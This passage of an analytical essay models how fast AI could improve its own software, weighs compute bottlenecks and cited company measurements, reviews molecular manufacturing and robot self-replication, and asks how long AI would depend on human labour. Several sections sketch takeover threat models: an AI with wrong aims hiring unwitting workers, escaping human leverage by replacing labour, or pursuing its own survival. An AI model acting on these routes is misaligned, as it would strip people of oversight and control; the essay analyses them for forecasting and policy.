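The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the growth rate, because they repeat some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves. If β is 0.5, the same number of researchers achieve half the growth rate once the software is four times as good.

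While people do the research, *S* grows mainly because companies hire more of them. Now suppose that AI takes over all the research and the number of computer chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so *S* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to

*A*^(λ−β)

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and the effect of a small difference between λ and β would add up over that many.

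| λ − β | Length of the tenth doubling, if the first is 1 | Length of all ten | All ten, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 5.8 | 2.9 years |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 3.5 | About 20 | 10 years |

In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 times as long as the first. No physical process can do this, so the equation must fail at some point. We can't use it to calculate how far AI would get before then.

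The starting speed also matters. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by ten and λ were 0.5, software would improve 3.2 times as fast, and a first doubling that would have taken six months would take less than two. Even if λ − β were −0.2, so that each doubling took longer than the last, all ten doublings would take only a little over three years, which could still be too fast for most governments to keep up.

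History gives a way to estimate λ/β. When software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must just make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. This implies that

λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects earlier estimates from several kinds of software.

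| Software | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of these ranges include 1, so they do not show whether growth would accelerate. The figures may also be too high if the number of chips stays fixed. AI companies made their past improvements while rapidly increasing the computing power used for training, and some new methods work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that methods for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If training runs stopped growing, some of this progress might stop too.

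### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, usually by training trial models. If the number of chips stayed fixed, better software would let a company do much more thinking but perhaps not run many more experiments. This compute bottleneck could stop an intelligence explosion even if λ were larger than β.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far thinking can replace experiments. Let *K* be the computing available for experiments and *L* the amount of thinking. If both matter equally and both start at 1, a standard formula for research effort is

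*S* = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 this becomes √(*KL*). With *K* fixed, more thinking multiplies research effort as follows:

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | No limit |

If σ is below 1, even unlimited thinking can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Growth could then keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning that ideas became easier to find as software improved. But then a constant number of human researchers could already have caused an explosion, which seems implausible. If σ is above 1, accelerating growth still requires λ to be larger than β.

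Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. A company that can easily replace thinking with computing should respond by using much more computing per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio.

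The study fitted two models to 27 observations of wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The first model used the raw amount of research computing and put σ at 2.58. At that value, if the relative price of computing fell by half, a company would use about six times as much of it per researcher. The second model allowed for the growing size of experiments. A company that wants to learn how its largest models behave may have to test ideas on models almost as large, so the same chips allow fewer useful experiments each year. This model put σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

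The two estimates imply opposite answers about whether an explosion would occur, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, though that number is one of the two inputs the model is meant to study. By contrast, Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

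The second model still has a point in its favour. If the first were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its estimate of σ, but the estimate changed enormously. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which companies would randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

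### Two kinds of progress

The basic equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much research AI gets out of a given amount of computing on those tasks.

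In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to learn new tasks. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks left to people would limit progress, and if it only learned new tasks, a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more work. Each kind of progress has its own version of λ/β, which Tadepalli calls its returns, and an explosion occurs only if both are above 1.

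Tadepalli estimates efficiency mainly from the falling price of running models that achieve the same score on a set of graduate-level science questions. Nobody publishes the share of research tasks that AI can do, so he infers its growth from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks that an AI completes in half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It found that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do. If people did half the work, one doubling would leave them with 20% and another with 8%. He attributes a little under half of the growth in AI's share to better software and the rest to more computing.

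| Kind of progress | Returns | 95% interval | Simulations with returns above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. A more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. At his central estimates, reducing efficiency returns by only about 6% would prevent an explosion, however quickly AI learned new tasks.

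The high estimate for capability is less certain than a single figure suggests. Tadepalli uses 96 tasks from METR's tests to estimate how research divides into short and long tasks, but METR did not choose them to represent an AI laboratory's work. His model also leaves out the computing that experiments need. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, progress could stall even with both of his conditions met. On the other hand, he assumes that people always keep some of the research tasks, and he counts superhuman judgement about what to study only as greater efficiency. Full automation or exceptional research judgement might therefore produce faster progress than his model allows.

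### What AI companies have measured

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several figures on how much AI helps their own research. Anthropic divided its work on new models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how far AI had taken over each one. By August 2026, it reported, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Cunningham and colleagues collect other figures:

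- Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared decisions about AI research, its model Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time. Its models from 2025 had managed 50%.
- Staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- OpenAI said that the share of its research computing spent on running AI to write code had grown a hundredfold in six months.

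None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity. OpenAI's share grew a hundredfold, so it must have started at 1% or less. It also measures what the company spent rather than what it got in return.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration. This is compatible with a large gain for individual engineers. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If pay reflects how much researchers contribute, making them four times as productive would increase total research effort by a factor of only

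4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how large the gains would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Since they put λ/β at about 1, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort to keep progress from slowing, or raise it by about 15% per point.

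Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. If the gain since then really was fourfold, each point added

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

This gain is below the 15% threshold even though the calculation treats an engineer's productivity as the whole research effort. With the smaller factor of 1.6, the gain falls to about 3% per point.

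But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is probably rising. In a separate note for METR, two of them say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor without human help. His evidence includes a test in which Anthropic asks its models to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically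 new ideas, but he thinks most AI research consists of scaling up a system, finding out what breaks and fixing it.

Clark's other evidence is less one-sided. When AI systems tried to improve small language models for particular tests, the best scored 25% to 28% in spring 2026, while versions trained by people scored 51%. Even if Clark is right about automation, an explosion might not follow, because fully automated research could still slow down if λ/β were below 1. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the combined pace of progress in computing and software would triple by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%. These forecasts don't necessarily conflict with Clark's, which is about automation rather than acceleration.

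### The case for friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research without causing a fast takeoff. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that each round of the feedback loop will lose some of its effect. He thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Lambert argues, in part, that AI automates research too narrowly. It is good at improving a single number, such as how well a model predicts text, but a model that scores better is not always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and much of the effort in training a leading model goes into gaining the last few per cent without damaging its other abilities. Lambert remembers similar excitement about automated machine learning during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, and says it never changed his job.

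Cunningham and colleagues show how narrow progress could cause a brief spurt and then a stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that use the same amount of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing used by that process, training would still need half as much as before, so overall efficiency would only double. Efficiency could also at most double if AI improved a program that already used chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency. Clark's training test may be an easier target than most research because its result is a single speed that a computer can check.

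Lambert also doubts that adding AI researchers will help much. A person who directs three or four AI agents gains a lot, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. Clark points out that AI could assign the tasks instead, and some products already let one agent direct several others. But copies of the same model tend to propose the same solutions. This would make λ smaller in the equation, and more efficient software would not solve the problem unless it also produced more varied ideas.

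The last obstacle Lambert describes, which he considers minor, is control over money and computing. An AI might be free to run small experiments, but he doesn't expect a company to let it spend billions of dollars on training without human approval. The need for approval would slow progress only while managers withheld it, and competition could push them to approve more and more.

His case is strongest against the idea that AI would quickly discover an entirely new approach to machine learning, and weaker against a few years of very rapid progress with existing methods, which he partly expects. He thinks AI might soon be able to replace most people who work remotely. If it did, workers could lose much of their bargaining power even without an intelligence explosion.

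### How speed would change people's prospects

People would need time to notice that an AI had the wrong aims, agree on what to do and do it. Suppose software efficiency doubles in the first six months after AI takes over research, which is slightly faster than the yearly tripling that Cunningham and colleagues use. Suppose also that a government needs 18 months to pass and enforce a law. The table shows how much AI software would improve during those 18 months.

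| When the government starts | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 12 times | 8 times | 6 times |
| Two years later | About 3,600 times | 8 times | 3.4 times |

The three cases look similar at first, so officials could not easily tell from early data whether an explosion had begun. If they waited two years to find out and growth was accelerating, they would pass the law far too late. The figure of 3,600 holds only if there are no bottlenecks, but even a much smaller figure would mean that most rules were obsolete before they took effect.

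Clark describes another danger, which is that alignment failures could accumulate over generations of AI. If a method of alignment works 99.9% of the time and each generation uses it to train the next, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. This assumes that nobody corrects any errors. People could inspect each generation and repair what they found, but only if they had time before the next one. They might have a year for each inspection if progress were slow, but in a fast takeoff they would probably have to rely on AI to do the inspecting.

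Speed would also affect bargaining between people. Suppose two countries have equally good researchers, but one starts six months ahead. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's AI stays twice as efficient. If instead λ − β is 0.2, the leader's advantage grows to about 76-fold after three and a half years, unless the other country copies its methods. The leader would then have little reason to honour an agreement it made when the two were nearly equal. This is a serious problem for Neyman's night watchman, which rival powers are supposed to design and inspect together, because they would have to finish negotiating before either pulled far ahead.

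In a takeoff based only on better software, AI companies would not need more workers, chips or electricity. Outsiders would therefore have little to withhold, and anyone who wanted to stop the process would have to shut down or seize existing computers. If progress depends on building more data centres, many more people have a say. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A slower takeoff would also leave time to try proposals such as Assadi's property rights for AI systems, which courts and legislatures could hardly put in place within a few months.

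But a slow takeoff also gives people time to become dependent on AI. They might gradually lose the skills to run their society, even though they would have many chances to use them. Suppose a country's electrical engineers each work for 40 years, their ages are evenly spread, and the power companies stop hiring because AI does the work better. After two years, 95% of the engineers are still of working age and could probably take over again. After 20 years, half have retired and the rest are out of practice. In a fast takeoff, people would still have the skills to run their society but perhaps no chance to use them.

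As with Goertzel's nanny, years of good service would also make people less willing to pay for human experts. To make use of a slow takeoff, a government would have to keep training people in essential work and regularly let them run parts of the system, even while AI could do the work better and more cheaply.

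## Nanotechnology, robots and how long AI would need human labour

An intelligence explosion in software would still leave AI dependent on the people who run the chip factories, repair the power lines and fix the cooling systems in data centres. Until machines can do these jobs, those people have some leverage over AI.

People can use this leverage only if they know whom they are working for and can act together. An AI with money could hire an electrician who had no idea who was paying him. A strike against AI might also cut off hospitals that use the same power lines. Computers would also keep running for a while after people stopped working. If 5% of a data centre's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would still work after ten years. Power and cooling would probably fail much sooner, so in the short run the people who maintain them have more leverage than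 the people who make new chips.

Robots might gradually replace the human labour that AI depends on. The usual proposal for how AI could stop needing people quickly is molecular manufacturing, in which programmable machines build objects by placing atoms or molecules one by one. If it worked as its proponents hope, a desktop machine could make almost anything from simple chemicals, including a copy of itself. An AI that controlled a few of these machines would need very little from the mines, ports and factories where people now work.

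### Drexler's proposal

Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random until they react. In the 1980s the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines called assemblers, which would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position so that they could bond only where the designer wanted. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, summarises Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler hoped assemblers would build things without pollution, make people nearly immortal and open the solar system to settlement, but feared that assemblers that copied themselves could threaten all life on Earth.

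*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis, describes a system more like an ordinary factory. Computers would control tiny conveyors and arms. The smallest arms would join molecules, a process called mechanosynthesis, and larger ones would assemble the results into bigger and bigger parts. Drexler expected such a factory to be extremely fast because small parts have so little distance to travel. If an arm a metre long can make one movement a second, an arm a millionth as long can make a million movements a second at the same speed of travel.

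Even this speed would be useless without an enormous number of arms. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A single arm that placed two of them at a time, a million times a second, would need

(5 × 10²⁵) / (2 × 10⁶) = 2.5 × 10¹⁹ seconds

or about 800 billion years. To make the kilogram in an hour, a factory would need about 7 × 10¹⁵ arms. Nobody could build that many individually, but if the number of arms doubled repeatedly, one would become enough after 53 doublings. The proposal therefore depends on machines that make more machines, even if no single device ever copies itself.

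### The exchange with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He told Drexler that *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology. But in a 2001 article in *Scientific American* he argued that assemblers were impossible. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes him as writing there that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

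Smalley thought an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and the assembler would need a finger to control each of them. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, there would not be room for them all. An atom might also bond to the finger carrying it and not come off.

Drexler replied in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold a molecule rather than separate atoms, and the atoms in it would keep each other in place. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) already do precise chemistry without a finger for every atom.

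Smalley answered that a molecule has even more atoms to control. He could accept that assemblers did precise chemistry if they worked like enzymes, but enzymes need water. Life has never made a crystal of silicon, steel or copper, and machines that worked only in water would have the same limits. He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect a damaged one. If Drexler meant to do equally subtle chemistry without water, Smalley asked what that chemistry was.

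Drexler's factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. He argued that holding molecules apart until they should react would prevent most unwanted reactions, and that chemical groups built in beside them could serve some of the functions of water. He thought engineers could deal with damage and mistakes by adding spare parts and designing the system to tolerate failures. With suitable molecules, he expected a million steps a second, as reliable as the switches in a computer.

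In the last letter, Smalley compared mechanosynthesis to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. Atoms have to move along a particular path to react correctly, and he thought a robot arm that pushed two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction. Drexler had suggested choosing different molecules or positions if a reaction went wrong. Smalley expected the combinations that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

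Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since his designs did not include them. Settling the argument about the list required experiments that neither man had in 2003.

### The National Research Council's verdict

The US Congress had asked whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules jostle and settle into a structure without anyone placing them. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found it feasible for materials and simple devices. But plain self-assembly cannot correct errors, so a product with more parts is more likely to contain a serious fault.

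The committee also considered the kind of factory Drexler described, which would need to work very fast, make very few errors and waste almost no energy to make large objects. It accepted that Drexler's calculations used established science, but pointed out that building the first such factory would require tools that did not yet exist. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it.

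The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such factories might eventually achieve, and recommended funding experiments. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, published 54 years before the first satellite launch, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

### Placing atoms since then

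In 1990, researchers at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell the company's initials in xenon atoms. The microscope moves a fine probe over a surface and measures the tiny current between them, and the probe can also push or pull atoms. By the mid-2000s, physicists could remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon and put single phosphorus atoms into the gaps.

Drexler's followers hoped to go much further. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. It planned to build commercial nanofactories by 2030, but nearly all its work was theoretical. The only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Hardly anyone has ever imaged the diamond surface the team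 needed, so it could not tell whether an attempt had worked. Titotal wrote that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

Three papers from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, have since made part of this assessment out of date. The company reversed the usual microscope setup by replacing the sharp metal probe with a flat piece of silicon, which it moves over molecules standing upright on another surface. Each molecule acts as a probe for imaging the silicon and as a tool that can add or remove atoms. The researchers line up a tool with the chosen site, turn off the voltage and push the two together, so that mechanical force drives the reaction.

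Barrera and colleagues removed single hydrogen atoms this way (*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, 2025). Cowie, Deimert and colleagues placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon after opening gaps in its protective hydrogen layer where they wanted the carbon to go (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). Blue, Morin and colleagues worked on bare silicon (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026).

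| Operation | Successes |
|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms in a prepared gap | 184 of 197 |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four carbon atoms | 45 of 49 |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | 27 of 32 |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms on bare silicon | 107 of 197 |
| Remove a silicon atom with a specialised tool, at −269 °C | 63 of 63 |
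| Remove a silicon atom with the same tool, at −196 °C | 100 of 100 |

For these few operations, Smalley was wrong to expect that a robot arm working in a vacuum would cause mostly the wrong reactions. Drexler's advice to change the conditions also worked. The tool placed carbon on bare silicon only 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. When Blue and colleagues replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened its legs, it removed silicon every time.

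But the list of reactions is still very short. The largest carbon pattern had 18 atoms, and the longest chain had four. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article on a website about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), argues that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems rather than laws of nature. People who hope for molecular repair of frozen brains have a reason to welcome this result, but the article acknowledges that the operations happen one at a time, that the researchers cannot yet reload a used tool, and that nobody has made a useful three-dimensional object. Freitas and Merkle co-authored all three papers, and the article lists replication by independent laboratories among the remaining steps.

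Error rates show how far there is to go. If the four steps in Cowie and colleagues' longest sequence succeed independently at the measured rates, the chance that all of them work is

0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70

A structure built in a million steps would need an error rate of about one in 100 million per step to have a 99% chance of coming out perfect. Researchers could tolerate far more errors if they corrected them along the way, and Blue and colleagues found and removed a stray silicon atom. But they check their work by taking a new image, which is practical for ten atoms but hopeless for 10²⁵ unless a vast number of machines do it at once.

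AI may help with the tedious work of moving molecules. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can move individual molecules to build custom materials. However, this automates a microscope, which is still far from using microscopes to manufacture at factory scale.

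Commercial products work at a much larger scale. The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay* reports that a Californian company has a "Matter Compiler" that builds small machines directly from code. The machines' smallest features measure a few microns, each several thousand atoms wide. The company says early customers already have its first product, a power switch for data centres, but the performance figures are the company's own.

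### Machines from chemistry and biology

Chemists can make huge numbers of molecular machines at once by letting the molecules assemble themselves. Three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for molecular lifts, muscles and axles. Others have made "nanocars" that roll across a surface at up to 300 nanometres an hour. At that speed, titotal calculates, a nanocar would take about eight years to cross a finger. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule and puts it down somewhere else when the acidity of the liquid changes. These machines perform one or two fixed movements, and none can follow instructions to build whatever a designer wants.

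Self-assembly can also produce precise materials. Technology Networks' *Scientists Create Atomically Precise Molecular Chains to Power Next Generation Tech* describes ribbons a few atoms wide, which researchers made by heating two kinds of molecule on gold until they joined. The researchers chose the molecules but did not position each one.

DNA is more programmable. Researchers can design strands that fold themselves into boxes, spheres and flasks, and one team used a DNA device to attack tumours in mice. Protein design has also advanced quickly with AI, and in 2024 David Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins. In 2025 his laboratory reported designing working enzymes from scratch, although researchers still have to make and test many candidates before they find good ones. Proteins and DNA are much closer to mass production than the work in Ottawa, but they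 are soft, most of them need water, and they cannot yet make a computer chip or a steel cable.

### Yudkowsky's quick route

In the essay *AGI Ruin*, which *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that uses biology to build non-biological machines. It designs proteins to act as simple machines, gets laboratories to make them, and uses them to build a second generation from tougher materials. The sequence ends with diamond-like "bacteria" that replicate using sunlight. Yudkowsky presents this as the least a superintelligence could do.

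Living cells show that molecular machines can build copies of themselves. An intelligent designer could try combinations that evolution would never reach, because evolution proceeds by small changes that must each work. Yudkowsky points out that critics once doubted whether even a superintelligence could predict protein structures, before AlphaFold largely did so.

Critics accept that cells replicate, but doubt that this means an AI could build diamond machines. Titotal asks why a wobbly protein would hold a chemical tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does. Smalley thought it impossible to get from soft machines that work in water to hard, dry ones, and protein design does not show how to do it.

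Other engineering problems come from working at a small scale. The essay *grey goo is unlikely* objects to the idea that tiny machines could melt their materials, as many 3D printers do, because nothing so small could keep one part much hotter than another. The time heat takes to spread depends on the square of the distance. In water, heat takes about seven seconds to spread across a millimetre, but only seven millionths of a second across a micron. The essay adds that replicating machines would need to find enough of every element they contained. Algae and bacteria often stop growing for lack of iron.

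Energy is a less serious problem for a factory than for something that lives outdoors. In one simulation that titotal discusses, pulling a tool away from a newly placed pair of carbon atoms takes about 5 electronvolts, or 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A kilogram contains 2.5 × 10²⁵ pairs, so this step alone would take

(2.5 × 10²⁵) × (8 × 10⁻¹⁹) = 2 × 10⁷ joules

A desktop factory that made a kilogram in an hour would therefore use about 5.6 kilowatts on it, as much as two or three electric kettles. Titotal also found the cost of energy acceptable. But a square metre in full sunlight receives only about one kilowatt, so diamond-like machines powered by sunlight would have to grow more slowly or recover most of the energy they used.

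Errors are a weaker objection to biological machines, such as Yudkowsky's early ones, than to diamond machines, because biological machines don't have to be perfect to work. A cell puts the wrong amino acid in about one of every 1,000 to 10,000 positions in a protein, but it survives because it makes many copies of each protein and destroys faulty ones.

Titotal's main objection is that theory cannot replace experiment. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for large groups of atoms, so chemists use approximations, which can take days or weeks to run even on a supercomputer. Somebody then has to prepare a sample and find out what went wrong. One reader replied that a patient AI could easily wait a few weeks or months. The length of the wait depends on how many experiments have to happen one after another. If developing a nanofactory took 2,000 rounds of experiment,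 each a day long and dependent on the result of the last, it would take five and a half years however fast the AI thought. With good enough theory it might take only 50 rounds, but nobody can know the number in advance.

Titotal's guess of 60 years is not really an answer to Yudkowsky, because it assumes research continues at the current rate. Even the discussion of how AI might speed up research covers only the next decade or so and assumes no intelligence explosion. The Nottingham team's trouble with diamond is also weaker evidence about nanofactories in general than it may seem, since Drexler chose diamond partly as a difficult test case. But the experiments in Ottawa do not support the idea that a superintelligence could get from proteins to nanofactories in days. Physics seems to allow some form of molecular manufacturing, but there is no good evidence about how long a superintelligence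 would need to develop it.

Some of titotal's readers objected that an AI would not need diamond machines to kill people, since engineered microbes might be enough. This is a fair point about extinction, but an AI that wanted to survive would still need a replacement for human labour.

### Robots that build robots

Ordinary robots could provide that replacement without any new chemistry. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, described how in *The industrial explosion* (2025). They expect three stages:

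- AI directs human workers, for example through headsets, so that people with little training can do skilled work. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. At first this robot economy might double about once a year, and it would speed up as the technology improved.
- Molecular manufacturing, if it proves possible, brings the doubling time down to weeks or days.

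People would lose some of their leverage before the robots arrived. During the first stage AI would still need huge numbers of workers, but it could train a replacement for a striking engineer in an afternoon, which a power company cannot easily do today.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why self-sustaining acceleration may be more likely in physical industry than in software. Software researchers need new ideas, which may become harder to find. A robot factory can double its output by building an identical factory, so any new ideas speed up growth further. This works only while there are enough materials and energy for the copies.

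Today's robots are growing in number much more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles roughly every eight years. Demand limits this growth as much as technology does, because most robots can do only a few repetitive jobs and many factories have no use for them. Robots that could do most human jobs would sell much faster.

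The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots since 2001, and its factory can run for up to 30 days without supervision. But the motors, chips and steel come from suppliers that employ people. Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. The robot company Figure reported that its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory during a trial of about 11 months that ended in 2025. Loading parts is one of the more predictable jobs in a car factory, whereas a robot repairing a flooded substation would have to cope with damage that nobody had planned for.

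One reader of *The industrial explosion* suggested biological robots instead. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, and insects rebuild their bodies completely when they change from larva to adult. An AI might grow a large mass of small creatures and turn them into larger ones that can work, without needing worldwide supply chains. Smalley's objection that biology can't make steel would not apply, because these creatures would use ordinary tools and furnaces, as people do. But no one knows how to design an animal, and feeding billions of them would require a whole industry.

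### From 1% of industry to all of it

Suppose robots that no longer need people control 1% of the world's industrial capacity. To match the whole of today's industry they need *n* doublings, where

2ⁿ = 100, so *n* = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6

| Doubling time | From 1% to 10% | From 1% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Eight years, like today's robots | 27 years | 53 years |
| One year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| One month | 3.3 months | 6.6 months |
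| One week | 23 days | 47 days |

People would have nearly seven years to respond if robot capacity doubled every year, and less than seven months if it doubled every month. Half of that time would pass before robots reached 10% of today's capacity. The starting point matters less than the speed of doubling, since robots that began with 0.1% of today's capacity would need only 3.3 more doublings.

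An AI would stop needing human labour once it had enough industry to maintain its own computers, power and robots, which might be 5% of today's capacity or less. An AI that started with 1% would reach 5% after 2.3 doublings. People's labour could therefore stop protecting them while they still held most of the world's industry.

Energy gives a rough check on these speeds. A solar panel today typically takes about a year to produce as much energy as people used to make it. If a robot economy spent all its solar energy on making more panels, its energy supply would double in

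1 year × ln 2 ≈ 0.7 years

or a little over eight months. So a doubling time of about a year is physically plausible, though a real economy has other uses for its energy. To double every month, panels would have to pay back their energy in about six weeks. Weekly doubling would require much better technology, and it could not last. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, while about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. Thirteen doublings would close that gap, in about three months at one a week, and the heat would endanger people well before then.

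Growth might also give one country an enormous lead, another possibility Davidson and MacAskill discuss. If a country with 10% of the world's industry doubled its output every year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would overtake the rest of the world combined in a little over three years. If workers elsewhere then refused to trade with it, their refusal would make little difference.

The calculation assumes that robots can do everything. If they could do only 95% of the work of building a factory and people had to do the rest, the same number of workers could build up to 20 times as many factories, or about 4.3 doublings, before the shortage of people held back growth. The few people whose work robots couldn't do would then have a great deal of leverage, as air traffic controllers do.

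Chips are a likely bottleneck. A company usually takes several years to build and equip an advanced chip factory, and the most advanced factories use lithography machines that have more than 100,000 parts and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Robots that could do everything except make chips would still depend on people, but a stockpile of chips could reduce that dependence. If each robot needed ten chips and an AI had a billion in storage, it could build 100 million robots, about 21 times the number of industrial robots at work in 2024, before it needed people to make more chips.

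## Whether people would live well without influence

Once robots could do everything AI needed, people would have no labour to withhold. Suppose this went as well as it could, and AI kept everyone safe, healthy and rich while making all the major decisions.

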